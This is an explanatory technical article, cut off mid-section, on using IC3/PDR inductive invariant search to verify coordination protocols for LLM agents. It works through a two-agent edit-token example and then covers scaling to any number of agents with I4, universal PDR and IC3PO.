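# Can IC3 invariant search prove AI agent coordination protocols safe?

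## Coordination protocols, safety and inductive invariants

IC3 is an algorithm developed in 2011 for hardware verification that proves a system can never reach a bad state. It does this by building an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step the system can take, and excludes the bad states. Researchers have since applied the same kind of search to distributed protocols, the rules separate computers use to decide things like who holds a lock or whether a transaction goes through. Groups of AI agents that share files, tools and messages also need such rules, which raises the question of whether IC3 can prove them safe.

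IC3 can prove the rules of a coordination protocol safe, within limits that depend on how people write the rules down. The proof covers the agents only where something makes them obey the rules, usually ordinary code that sits between the agents and whatever they share. A successful run of IC3 on a small model shows only that an invariant holds for a system of that size. It takes another argument to show that the invariant holds at every size, and a third to show that the running agents behave as the model describes.

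### LLM agents and their shared rules

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses messages and tool calls. Before each choice, the model reads a text called the context. The agent often also has a longer-lasting memory, such as a notes file or a database. A coordination protocol is the set of rules for which agent may send, take, write or decide what, and when.

Such protocols are often simple. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes sixteen instances of Anthropic's Claude model working on one codebase. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared directory. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to pick a different one.

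Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried something similar with a shared coordination file and a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents forgot to release the lock, tried to acquire locks they already held, and sometimes updated the file without taking the lock at all. More prompting did not help, Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

Cursor's locking rule may well have been sound, but the company would have learned little from a proof of it, because an agent could write to the file without the lock. In Carlini's setup, git enforces only the part of the rule that prevents double claims. Nothing in the mechanism he describes would stop an agent from working on a task it had never claimed.

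A protocol also leaves out most of what people care about in an agent's work. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) proves properties of the message-passing structure, such as freedom from deadlock (a state in which agents wait on each other forever). It treats LLM calls, tool calls and human decisions as opaque functions that could return anything of the right type, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the answers are correct or the task succeeds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, calls checking protocols between agents a tractable sub-problem, but finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents piece by piece.

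### Transition systems and safety properties

Proving anything about a protocol requires first writing it as a transition system. *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues) uses the standard definition of a transition system as a set of states S, a set of initial states S₀ within S, and a relation R that specifies which states can follow which. In practice, a state is an assignment of values to a list of variables. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state.

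A safety property is a condition that every reachable state must satisfy, such as "no two agents hold the edit token". A liveness property requires that something must happen at some point, such as "every agent that asks for the token eventually gets it". A protocol that never gives the token to anyone satisfies this safety property but not the liveness property.

Protocols are usually written for any number of participants. Fixing the numbers of agents, messages and values gives an instance with finitely many states. In *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+*, Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2022) do this for a lock-server protocol by declaring, for example, exactly two servers and two clients. They also warn that an invariant can pass every check on one instance and fail on a larger one.

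### The edit-token protocol

Suppose two agents may edit a shared file, but only while holding a single token that a coordinator issues. Five Boolean variables describe the situation:

- f: the token is free, in the coordinator's hands
- g1, g2: a grant to agent 1 or agent 2 is in transit
- h1, h2: agent 1 or agent 2 holds the token

Initially only f is true. For each agent i there are three kinds of step:

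| Step | Needs | Clears | Sets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant i | f | f | g_i | The coordinator sends the token to agent i |
| take i | g_i | g_i | h_i | Agent i reads the grant and now holds the token |
| release i | h_i | h_i | f | Agent i returns the token |

The safety property is not (h1 and h2).

The g variables are needed because messages take time. After the coordinator sends a grant and before the agent reads it, neither of them holds the token. Similarly, a client of the lock server in *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2022) holds the lock only once it receives a grant message. That server also keeps a queue of waiting clients and lets a client send duplicate requests. The edit-token protocol omits both. It also treats releases as instantaneous, whereas a real system would need a message for them.

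Token-passing examples of this size are still in use. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) includes a decentralized lock in which nodes pass a token directly to each other. Each grant is numbered so that a node cannot use an old grant to get the lock back.

Any step in the table whose condition holds may happen next. The table doesn't specify which agent the coordinator should favour or when an agent should release what it holds, and this freedom represents whatever the language model might choose.

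Five variables allow 2⁵ = 32 states, but the protocol can reach only five. A grant leads from the state with f alone to g1 alone or g2 alone. A take then leads to h1 alone or h2 alone, and a release leads back to f alone. Exactly one variable is true in every reachable state, so the two agents never hold the token at the same time and the protocol is safe.

### A true property that induction cannot prove

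That argument worked by listing the reachable states, which is painless for five and hopeless for many real protocols. Induction avoids the list. An inductive invariant is a condition Inv that passes three checks:

- Initiation: every initial state satisfies Inv.
- Consecution: if a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that can follow it.
- Implication of safety: every state that satisfies Inv satisfies the safety property.

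The first two checks together guarantee that Inv holds in every reachable state, however long the run, and the third guarantees that those states are safe. Each check concerns a single state or a single step, so proving safety doesn't require exploring whole runs.

The safety property itself does not work as Inv. It passes initiation, since neither agent holds the token at the start, and it trivially implies itself, but it fails consecution. In the state where h1 and g2 are true and everything else is false, agent 1 holds the token while a grant to agent 2 is on its way. This state satisfies the safety property because only one agent holds the token. When agent 2 then reads its grant (take 2), both agents hold the token, which violates the property.

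This state is a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the candidate but has a successor that does not. It is not a bug in the protocol, which can never reach this state because it would require two tokens. But consecution is checked one step at a time, regardless of whether the starting state is reachable, and "not (h1 and h2)" does not rule out a second token. Of the 24 states that satisfy the safety property, eight are counterexamples of this kind, four with h1 and g2 true and four with h2 and g1 true, and all eight are unreachable.

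The same thing happens in programs that aren't distributed. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley, who devised the algorithm, uses a loop that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeatedly adds x to y and 1 to x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but induction fails to prove it because of the state x = −1, y = 1, which the loop never reaches. Induction succeeds once the fact that x ≥ 0 is added.

For the edit token, the missing fact is that at most one of the five variables is true. This condition is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, and each step preserves it, because a step needs one variable to be true, so the others are false, and it then clears that variable and sets one other. The condition also implies that h1 and h2 cannot both be true. IC3 builds conditions like this from small clauses, adding them one after another to rule out counterexamples to induction.

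Six states satisfy the new condition, one more than the protocol can reach. In the extra state all five variables are false, as if the token had been lost. This state is harmless because no step leads out of it. *Model Checking*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, shows the general situation as nested regions, with the reachable states inside the invariant and the invariant inside the property. Padon and colleagues note that every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, its exact set of reachable states, but that set may be very awkward to describe. A looser condition is useful because it can be short. Their statement assumes a language that can express the invariant, and a tool that searches in a less expressive language can fail on a safe system.

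How much strengthening a property needs depends on the details of the model. In the lock server of Schultz and colleagues, a client gets the lock in one indivisible step with no message in transit, and it is enough to add the condition that if a server's lock is free, no client holds it. The same condition would be enough for the edit-token protocol without g1 and g2.

Protocols of practical size need many such conditions, and finding them usually takes weeks to months of expert effort, according to *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is two-phase commit, in which nodes vote on whether to complete a transaction. One safety requirement is that whenever a node has decided to abort, a flag is set to record that some node voted no or failed. Induction fails on a state where an abort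 signal has been sent but the flag is unset. That state counts as safe because no node has decided yet, but in the next step a node can abort with the flag still unset.

### Why test runs cannot replace an invariant

Running the two agents a few thousand times and watching them is a poor substitute for a proof, even though it would give the right answer for the protocol as written. A small change to the protocol shows why.

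Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, puts the time between an LLM agent reading shared data and committing a result at seconds to minutes. An engineer might reasonably add a timeout so that the coordinator marks the token free again if a grant goes unanswered for five minutes. In the model, this is a new step that requires g_i to be true and sets f to true, but leaves g_i true because the old grant is still in the agent's inbox.

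Now the following run is possible. The coordinator grants the token to agent 1, which is busy. The timeout fires, and the coordinator grants the token to agent 2, which takes it. Agent 1 then reads its message and takes the token too, so both agents edit the file. This never happens in testing if both agents always answer within a minute, so a thousand clean runs would not rule it out. The state just before the collision, with h2 and g1 true, is the counterexample to induction above with the two agents swapped. This state was unreachable until the timeout was added.

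Checking the old invariant against the new rules reveals the problem without anyone having to trace a run. "At most one variable is true" fails on the timeout step, which starts with only g1 true and ends with both g1 and f true. The failed check identifies the rule to examine, and here that rule does cause the problem. A failed check alone does not prove that a protocol is unsafe, since a different invariant might have worked.

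Real errors can take many more steps to reach. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (*Communications of the ACM*, April 2015) describes a flaw in the replication design of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, that could lose data. The shortest sequence of events that exposed the flaw had 35 high-level steps. A model checker, a program that explores the states of a formal model, found it after design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing with injected faults had missed it.

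A model checker can prove a finite protocol instance safe by exploring it exhaustively, sometimes quickly. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write coordination protocols for 48 multi-agent tasks and checked each protocol over all interleavings and all choices open to the agents. Eighteen failed on the first attempt, mostly because of deadlocks. All passed after at most four rounds of repair, and every check finished within a minute, including one for seven agents with 7.7 million distinct states. But these results hold only within the bounds of the model, which has a fixed set of agents and limited message queues. An inductive invariant for the same instance proves no more than the exhaustive search, but it gives a reason why the protocol is safe, often a short one, that a person can read and that may carry over to more agents.

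Tests are still needed to check the running system, which no invariant can do. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a tool that Amazon built in 2023 to compare the logs of live systems with the behaviour their formal specifications allow. Amazon uses it alongside model checking and proof because code can depart from a correct design.

### What can grow without limit

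The two-agent edit token is finite in every respect. Real agent systems can grow in at least five directions, each of which causes its own difficulty for a proof:

- Number of agents: Lin describes hundreds of workers on one codebase, and a model with h1 and h2 covers exactly two.
- Queue length: channels can hold any number of unread messages in the model of Bollig and colleagues, while Xia and colleagues cap each at three by default.
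- Message content: an agent can write any text at all into a message, and the five Boolean variables record none of it.
- Agent memory: context and stored notes pile up as an agent works and can sway every later choice.
- Set of actors and tools: Cursor's planners spawn sub-planners in the middle of a run, and Khan models the list of available tools as shared data that can change while an agent is still composing its next action.

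## How IC3 searches for an inductive invariant

A program can find the edit-token protocol's missing invariant without human help. Bradley (2011) described a method for doing this in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* and called his program ic3, short for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". He didn't name the method itself, so Een, Mishchenko and Brayton called it property-directed reachability, or PDR, in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*. Researchers now call the algorithm either IC3 or PDR.

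IC3 uses a SAT solver for its logical reasoning. A SAT solver takes a formula over Boolean variables and either returns values that make it true (the formula is satisfiable) or establishes that no such values exist (it is unsatisfiable). In the formulas below, I describes the initial states, T the transition relation and P the safety property. A prime refers to the state after a step, so P′ means that P holds in the next state. The symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A literal is a variable or its negation. A single state of the edit-token protocol is a conjunction of five literals, so its negation is a clause of five literals.

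### Frames

IC3 maintains a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. Frame Fᵢ is a formula that is true in every state the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually in some unreachable states too. Every frame after F₀ consists of P and a set of clauses. The search tightens the frames by adding clauses, and it always preserves four conditions:

1. F₀ = I.
2. Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁, so each frame allows every state that the previous frame allows.
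3. Fᵢ ⇒ P, so no frame allows a violation.
4. Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁′, so a step from a state in one frame always lands in the next frame.

If two adjacent frames are the same formula Fᵢ, condition 4 implies that any step from Fᵢ stays in Fᵢ, which is consecution. Conditions 1 and 2 give initiation, and condition 3 gives safety. The shared formula is therefore an inductive invariant, and IC3 can stop.

### Blocking a state

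After ruling out violations in zero steps or one, IC3 sets F₁ = P and k = 1. It then checks whether any state in the last frame, Fₖ, is one step from a violation by giving the solver the formula Fₖ ∧ T ∧ ¬P′. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns such a state s, called a counterexample to induction. Either the system can reach s and is therefore unsafe, or Fₖ is too loose because it includes a state the system can't reach.

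IC3 records a proof obligation (s, k), meaning that it must show the state s to be unreachable within k steps. It uses a solver to look for a predecessor of s in frame k−1, with the formula Fₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′. If the solver returns a predecessor t, IC3 adds the obligation (t, k−1) and repeats the search from t. If the search reaches an initial state, the chain of states is a run that ends in a violation.

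Otherwise some state in the chain has no predecessor in the frame before it, and its negation is a clause that IC3 can add. The general condition is relative induction. A clause c is inductive relative to Fᵢ₋₁ if

- I ⇒ c, and
- Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ c ∧ T ⇒ c′.

This is ordinary induction limited to the first i steps. The clause holds at the start, and each of those steps begins in a state that satisfies Fᵢ₋₁, so the clause still holds after each one. IC3 can therefore add it to F₁ through Fᵢ, even if it fails after more than i steps.

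The clause ¬s excludes only one state. IC3 therefore generalises it by dropping literals one at a time and repeating the relative induction query. If the shorter clause still passes the query and holds in all initial states, IC3 leaves the literal out; otherwise it puts the literal back. Each dropped literal doubles the number of states the clause excludes. With five variables, a five-literal clause excludes one state and a two-literal clause excludes eight.

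Tel Aviv University's *Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness* points out that without dropping literals, IC3 would do little more than list states. Een and colleagues found that this step took about 80 percent of the running time. It appears to be worth the time. Bradley tried a variant that produced weaker clauses more quickly, and it proved 28 fewer designs safe on the benchmarks of the 2010 Hardware Model Checking Competition.

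Once no state in Fₖ is one step from a violation, IC3 opens a new frame Fₖ₊₁ = P and tries to push old clauses forward. A clause c in Fᵢ can also go into Fᵢ₊₁ if Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ c′. The whole algorithm, in a simplified recursive form, is short:

```
prove():
  if SAT(I ∧ ¬P) or SAT(I ∧ T ∧ ¬P'): return UNSAFE
  F[0] := I;  F[1] := P;  k := 1
  repeat:
    while SAT(F[k] ∧ T ∧ ¬P'), giving a state s:
      if not block(s, k): return UNSAFE
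    F[k+1] := P
    for i = 1 to k, for each clause c in F[i]:
      if UNSAT(F[i] ∧ T ∧ ¬c'): add c to F[i+1]
    if F[i] = F[i+1] for some i from 1 to k:
      return SAFE, with invariant F[i]
    k := k + 1

block(s, i):
  while SAT(F[i-1] ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s'), giving a state t:
    if i = 1: return false          (t is an initial state)
    if not block(t, i-1): return false
  c := ¬s with as many literals dropped as possible
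  add c to F[1], ..., F[i]
  return true
```

| Query | If satisfiable | If unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Fₖ ∧ T ∧ ¬P′ | The solver returns a state one step from a violation | IC3 opens the next frame |
| Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′ | The solver returns a predecessor of s, which becomes the next obligation | ¬s is inductive relative to Fᵢ₋₁ |
| Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ c ∧ T ∧ ¬c′, with c a shortened clause | The solver returns a step that breaks c, so the dropped literal goes back | The shorter clause can stand if it holds initially |
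| Fᵢ ∧ T ∧ ¬c′ | The solver returns a step from Fᵢ that breaks c, so c stays where it is | c also goes into Fᵢ₊₁ |

Practical implementations keep obligations in a queue and handle those from the earliest frame first. After blocking a state in one frame, they also work to block it in later frames, because a state that leads to a violation must be excluded from all of them.

### The search on the edit-token protocol

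The notation {g2, h1} means the state in which only g2 and h1 are true, so agent 1 holds the token while a grant to agent 2 is in transit. A solver may return any state that fits a query, but for this run we assume it always returns one with exactly two true variables.

In round 1, IC3 considers the state {g2, h1}, which is one step from a violation. The initial state cannot lead to it in one step, so IC3 can block it in F₁, and generalisation shrinks the blocking clause to ¬h1. This clause is false in general, because agent 1 sometimes holds the token, but no agent can hold it after only one step. The state {g1, h2} gives ¬h2 in the same way. Both clauses can become false at the second step, so IC3 propagates neither to F₂.

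**Round 2.** F₂ starts as P alone, so IC3 finds {g2, h1} again. It now has a predecessor in F₁, namely {g1, g2}, where grants to both agents are in transit. The initial state cannot lead to {g1, g2}, so IC3 adds ¬g1 ∨ ¬g2 to F₁. It cannot drop either literal, because the coordinator may send a grant to either agent in the first step. With {g1, g2} excluded, {g2, h1} has no predecessor left in F₁, so IC3 adds ¬g2 ∨ ¬h1 to F₂. It then adds the mirror-image clause, ¬g1 ∨ ¬h2.

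In round 3, blocking {g2, h1} in F₃ is harder because F₂ does not contain ¬h1. IC3 must now block two predecessors of this state, {g1, g2} and {f, h1}, from which the coordinator can send a grant to agent 2. In trying to block {f, h1}, IC3 finds the predecessor {f, g1}, and in trying to block {g1, g2}, it finds {f, g2}. The mirror-image search adds {f, h2}.

In **round 4**, F₄ already excludes all states one step from a violation because of the clauses IC3 pushed forward at the end of round 3. IC3 adds F₅ but cannot push any clause forward.

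**Round 5.** The search follows its longest chain, from {g2, h1} in F₅ back through {f, h1} and {f, g1} to {g1, h1} in F₂. In {g1, h1}, agent 1 holds the token while another grant to agent 1 is in transit. A person could easily overlook this state because one agent with two tokens breaks no rule, but when agent 1 releases one of them, the coordinator can give it to agent 2. No state in F₁ leads to {g1, h1}, because F₁ still contains ¬h1, the clause that is false in general. IC3 learns ¬g1 ∨ ¬h1, and then learns ¬g2 ∨ ¬h2 from the same case with the agents swapped.

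F₂ now excludes all ten pairs of the five variables. IC3 pushes every clause forward to F₃, which makes the two frames equal, so the search stops. The table shows how many pairs each frame excludes at the end of each round, after pushing.

| Round | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ | F₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The resulting invariant consists of the safety property ¬h1 ∨ ¬h2 and nine more clauses of the same form. Together they mean that at most one of the five variables is true, which is how a person would state the invariant.

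The same search also finds the bug that the timeout introduced. With the timeout step in the model, {f, g1} has a new predecessor, {g1}, which the initial state {f} can reach. The backward chain from {g1, h2} therefore runs through {g1, g2}, {f, g1} and {g1} to {f}. Reading the chain forwards and adding the final step gives the five-step run in which both agents take the token. Somenzi and Bradley caution in *IC3* that the violating run IC3 finds need not be the shortest.

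### Why ten clauses and no fewer

Removing any one of the ten clauses breaks the proof. The state in which only the removed clause's two variables are true satisfies the other nine clauses, but it either violates safety or has a successor that violates one of those nine.

| Pair no longer excluded | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | Safety itself fails |
| g1 and h2, or g2 and h1 | The waiting agent takes its token, giving h1 and h2 |
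| g1 and g2 | Agent 1 takes its token, giving g2 and h1 |
| f and h1, or f and h2 | The coordinator grants to the other agent, giving g2 and h1, or g1 and h2 |
| f and g1, or f and g2 | The coordinator grants to the other agent, giving g1 and g2 |
| g1 and h1, or g2 and h2 | The agent releases one token, giving f and g1, or f and g2 |

No other choice of clauses would be shorter. Following the table upwards from any two-token state leads to a violation, so every inductive invariant must exclude all ten such states. Take {f, g1}. A clause that is false there can contain only the literals ¬f, ¬g1, g2, h1 and h2. It must be true in the reachable state {f}, where only ¬g1 of these literals holds, and in the reachable state {g1}, where only ¬f does. So it must contain both ¬f and ¬g1, and it cannot exclude any of the other nine pairs. The same reasoning applies to each pair, so the invariant needs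 at least ten clauses.

With N agents there are 2N + 1 variables and N(2N + 1) pairs, so expressing that there is at most one token takes 20,100 clauses for a hundred agents. Replacing these clauses with one statement about any number of agents requires the methods in the next section.

### Facts that hold only for a while

IC3 collects clauses like ¬h1 that are false in the long run, whereas an earlier algorithm by Bradley and Zohar Manna accepted a clause only if it could prove, using the clauses already proved, that the clause always holds. That algorithm would get stuck on the edit-token protocol. To prove that f and h1 are never true together, it would first have to prove that f and g1 are never true together. That proof depends on g1 and h1 never being true together, which in turn depends on f and h1 never being true together. All three clauses are true, but the algorithm can't prove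 any of them without already having proved another.

Somenzi and Bradley identify this kind of circular dependence as the main weakness of the earlier algorithm, which then had to exclude states one by one. IC3 avoids this because a clause only has to hold for a limited number of steps. In F₁, ¬h1 immediately excludes two of the three pairs. The clauses that depend on one another can then enter later frames and move forward together, until they support each other without ¬h1.

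### Why the search ends, and how to check its answer

Each frame allows every state that the previous one allows, plus at least one more unless the two allow exactly the same states. A finite system eventually runs out of states to add, so two neighbouring frames must eventually allow the same ones. For n Boolean variables, Bradley bounds the number of rounds by 2ⁿ + 1. The bound is 33 for the edit token, which took five rounds. If two neighbouring frames allow the same states through different clauses, pushing copies the missing clauses across and makes the frames identical. Each round also ends, because every blocked state is removed from a frame and never returns to it.

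As Een and colleagues remark, such an enormous bound does not explain why the algorithm does well in practice. A later section covers how hard the problem can get.

Another solver can verify IC3's answer without relying on IC3's code. It takes the final clauses and runs the three checks for an inductive invariant, however long the search took.

The Hardware Model Checking Competition, where research groups compare their tools, has made this routine. Since 2024, its main track for circuits described bit by bit has required a certificate with every claim of safety (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, 2025). The certificate is itself a circuit that must have an inductive property and simulate the original circuit. A separate program, Certifaiger, checks both requirements with SAT solvers.

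In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found the 2024 certificates compact and quick to verify. In *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report that checking the bit-level results took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours of solving, and that nine of 992 safety certificates were wrong. A wrong certificate leaves the tool's claim unproved, though the circuit may still be safe.

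### Other ways to search

For the edit token as written, explicit enumeration of the reachable states is a better tool than IC3, since it finishes after five states. With a hundred agents there are still only 201 reachable states, far fewer than the 20,100 clauses of the invariant.

Adding irrelevant detail reverses the comparison. Suppose the model also contains forty on/off settings that agents can flip at any time. The number of reachable states rises from five to about 5.5 trillion, but the same ten clauses still prove safety, because generalisation drops the forty settings from each clause as they make no difference. IC3 is therefore attractive when the state space is very large but the proof of safety is short. The model-checking results of Xia and colleagues suggest that many small coordination protocols don't have very large state spaces.

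Bounded model checking also uses a SAT solver, but on whole runs. It chains m copies of the transition relation, requires the first state to be initial and the last to be a violation, and uses the solver to look for values that satisfy the resulting formula. This is a good way to find bugs, but an unsatisfiable formula shows only that no violation occurs in m steps. Two steps are enough to reach every reachable state of the edit token, but bounded model checking does not show this. Bradley concedes that IC3 is often slower at finding bugs, but notes that industrial users have found deep bugs with it that other formal techniques missed.

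Bounded checking can be extended into a proof method called k-induction, which assumes that P has held for k states in a row and checks that it holds in the next. For the edit token, this check fails for every k. From the unreachable state {f, h1}, agent 1 can receive a second token, release one and take the other, which leads back to {f, h1}. It can repeat this loop any number of times without violating P, and then the coordinator can violate P by giving the spare token to agent 2. Requiring all the states in the run to be different makes the method work for finite systems, but the k it needs can be far too large to be practical.

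IC3 poses many small queries and never joins copies of the transition relation together. For one Intel circuit in Bradley's experiments, the proof took 389,065 queries, 3,372 clauses and about five minutes.

### Performance on hardware

Bradley's program came third in the 2010 competition, even though it used a SAT solver that was already considered outdated. The leading tool today is rIC3. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 840 circuit problems from the 2019, 2020 and 2024 competitions. Using a single thread and at most an hour per problem, rIC3's IC3 engine solved 606, while Bradley's reference implementation solved 486.

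Part of the gain comes from a SAT solver built for IC3's queries, which typically take only milliseconds. rIC3 solved 564 with a general-purpose solver instead. Bradley had earlier observed that swapping solvers can change IC3's performance widely even when the average query time stays the same, because the solver's choice of states determines which clauses IC3 learns.

In the October 2025 competition, rIC3 won the bit-level safety track. It solved 274 of 330 problems within an hour each on 16 cores, proving 175 circuits safe and finding violations in 99. Preiner and colleagues had first removed every problem that all entrants could solve within ten seconds, so the score understates how IC3 does on ordinary circuits. The score also reflects methods other than IC3. The 2024 competition version of rIC3 ran eleven IC3 configurations in parallel with four of bounded model checking and one of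 k-induction, and used the first answer.

These results are only a rough guide to how IC3 would perform on agent protocols. A protocol with fixed numbers of agents and messages can be encoded as a circuit, but how hard it is to verify depends on whether the modeller's chosen variables can express a short invariant. Su and colleagues report that IC3 struggles with designs whose invariants cannot be written concisely as clauses over state variables. Allowing clauses to include a circuit's internal signals as well solved some otherwise unsolved problems, but fewer problems overall.

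rIC3 is also relatively inefficient on arithmetic, and it cannot handle arrays, the usual way to represent a memory with many numbered cells. In the 2025 track that included arrays, the winning tool, Pono, solved 165 of 310 problems. A detailed model of agents' inboxes or notes would probably need arrays, unless its author reduced them to a few Boolean variables, as the edit-token protocol does with its grants.

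## From a few agents to any number of agents

The edit-token protocol needs ten clauses for two agents and 20,100 for a hundred, but they all follow six patterns. Here g(a) means "a grant to agent a is in transit", h(a) means "agent a holds the token" and, as before, f means "the token is free".

| Statement | Clauses for 2 agents | 3 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two different agents hold the token (the safety property) | 1 | 3 | 4,950 |
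| No two different agents have grants in transit | 1 | 3 | 4,950 |
| No agent holds the token while a different agent has a grant in transit | 2 | 6 | 9,900 |
| No agent holds the token while it has a grant in transit itself | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| No agent has a grant in transit while the token is free | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| No agent holds the token while the token is free | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 20,100 |

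Each row is a quantified statement, which uses "for all" (∀) or "exists" (∃) instead of naming particular agents, so it stays the same length however many agents there are. People see these patterns easily, but a program needs a way to generalize clauses about agents 1 and 2 to all agents and then check the result, because a third agent may allow behavior that is impossible with two.

This problem affects only proofs, because a single run in which two agents both take the token disproves the claim that the protocol is safe for any number of agents.

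### I4: putting "for all" in front

The simplest approach is to guess that whatever holds for the agents in a small instance holds for all agents. *I4* (Ma, Goel and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. It fixes a small number of each kind of participant and runs Averroes, a model checker based on IC3, to get an invariant for that instance. It then replaces the names in each clause with variables and puts "for all" in front. If two participants in a clause are of the same kind, I4 adds the condition that they are different. The clause ¬g1 ∨ ¬g2 becomes "for all different agents a and b, not g(a) or not g(b)", which is the second row of the table.

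A separate program called Ivy then checks whether the statements are inductive with no limit on size. There are two ways to fail:

- If a step can break the safety property, the instance was too small. I4 adds one participant and starts again.
- If a step can break one of the other statements, that statement may be true only in the small instance, or the whole set may be too weak. I4 cannot tell these cases apart. It removes failing statements until the rest pass or until the safety property fails, and in the latter case it moves to a larger instance.

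This worked on all seven protocols in the main evaluation. A lock server took under a second, starting from one server and two clients. Two-phase commit needed an instance with six nodes. A lock that nodes pass among themselves needed only two nodes and four time periods, but Averroes produced 629 clauses for it, and 241 remained after I4 removed the redundant ones. On Paxos, a widely used protocol for reaching agreement among unreliable computers, Averroes ran out of memory even on small instances.

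I4 also cannot produce a statement that contains "exists", so Ma and colleagues had to write their model of two-phase commit carefully to avoid needing one.

### Universal PDR: no fixed size

Universal PDR runs IC3's search on first-order formulas, which can express properties of all agents or some agents directly. *Property-Directed Inference of Universal Invariants or Proving Their Absence* (Karbyshev, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for programs that handle linked lists, and researchers later applied it to distributed protocols.

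The solver still returns one concrete state at a time, with some definite number of agents. What changes is how the algorithm blocks it. Take the state with two agents in which one holds the token and the other has a grant in transit. Universal PDR writes down the state's diagram, a formula that lists every fact about the agents but leaves out their names and their total number:

"There are two different agents x and y such that h(x), not g(x), g(y), not h(y), and not f."

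A state with fifty agents also satisfies this formula if two of them fit the description, so blocking the diagram excludes the pattern for any number of agents. The negation of a diagram is always a "for all" statement, and universal PDR strengthens it by dropping facts from the diagram, much as ordinary IC3 drops literals. Here it could drop everything except h(x), g(y) and x ≠ y, leaving "no agent holds the token while a different agent has a grant in transit".

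If universal PDR stops, it has found an invariant made of "for all" statements, a real violation, or a proof that no such invariant exists for the relations in the model. The third outcome is possible because a "for all" statement that is true of a group of agents is also true of any part of the group. So if an invariant of this kind excludes a state, it must also exclude every larger state that contains it. It must exclude every predecessor as well, because otherwise a step would lead out of the invariant. If the search goes back from a violation through predecessors and larger states and reaches an initial state, any such invariant would have to exclude that initial state. But an invariant must include every initial state, so no invariant of this kind exists. The protocol may still be safe, because the chain need not be a run of the system.

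This is more informative than a timeout, because the user learns that "for all" statements over these relations are not enough. But universal PDR may also never stop, for reasons the next section explains.

### IC3PO: learning every copy of a clause at once

In the previous section, IC3 learned ¬g2 ∨ ¬h1 and then had to find its mirror image, ¬g1 ∨ ¬h2. This second search was unnecessary because swapping agent 1 and agent 2 leaves the protocol's rules unchanged. Goel and Sakallah's tool IC3PO, described in *On Symmetry and Quantification* (2021), uses this symmetry to avoid the repeated search. When IC3PO learns a clause, it adds every version that renaming the agents can produce, a set they call the clause's orbit.

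The extra clauses need no extra solver queries. Renaming agents turns each initial state into an initial state and each legal step into a legal step. It also leaves every frame unchanged, because IC3PO adds only complete orbits to a frame. If no step from the previous frame leads to a state that breaks the original clause, no step from that frame leads to a state that breaks a renamed copy either.

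IC3PO then replaces the orbit with a single quantified statement. It derives this statement from the original clause, based on how many of the agents appear in the clause and whether they play the same part in it. Two agents play the same part if swapping them leaves the meaning of the clause unchanged. The examples below use three agents and only illustrate the rules. The second and third are not true of the edit-token protocol.

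| What the clause looks like | Quantifiers | Example | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It names some of the agents but not all | For all | ¬g1 ∨ ¬g2 | No two different agents have grants in transit |
| It names all the agents, and they all play the same part | Exists | g1 ∨ g2 ∨ g3 | Some agent has a grant in transit |
| It names all the agents, a fixed few play parts of their own, and the rest play the same part | For all, exists | ¬h1 ∨ g2 ∨ g3 | For every agent that holds the token, some other agent has a grant in transit |

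The idea is to consider how the clause would change in a larger instance. A clause that names two of three agents would presumably still name two of four, but there would be more copies of it. A clause that names all three would presumably grow to name all four, which is what "some agent" looks like written out in full. When a protocol has several kinds of participant, such as nodes and values, IC3PO applies the rules to each kind separately and combines the results.

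Goel and Sakallah prove that the quantified statement is equivalent to the orbit at the size where IC3PO learned it, but its meaning at other sizes is an extrapolation.

### Why two agents are too few

The extrapolation goes wrong with two agents. The clause ¬g1 ∨ ¬g2 includes every agent, all in the same role, so IC3PO generalizes it to "some agent has no grant in transit". This is equivalent to the clause for two agents but much weaker for three, because two of them may have grants in transit as long as the third does not.

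The clause ¬h1 ∨ ¬g2 also names both agents, but in different roles. It becomes "for every agent that holds the token, some other agent has no grant in transit", which is again too weak. The clauses that name only one agent, such as ¬f ∨ ¬g1, correctly become "for all" statements. The user supplies the safety property in quantified form, so it needs no extrapolation.

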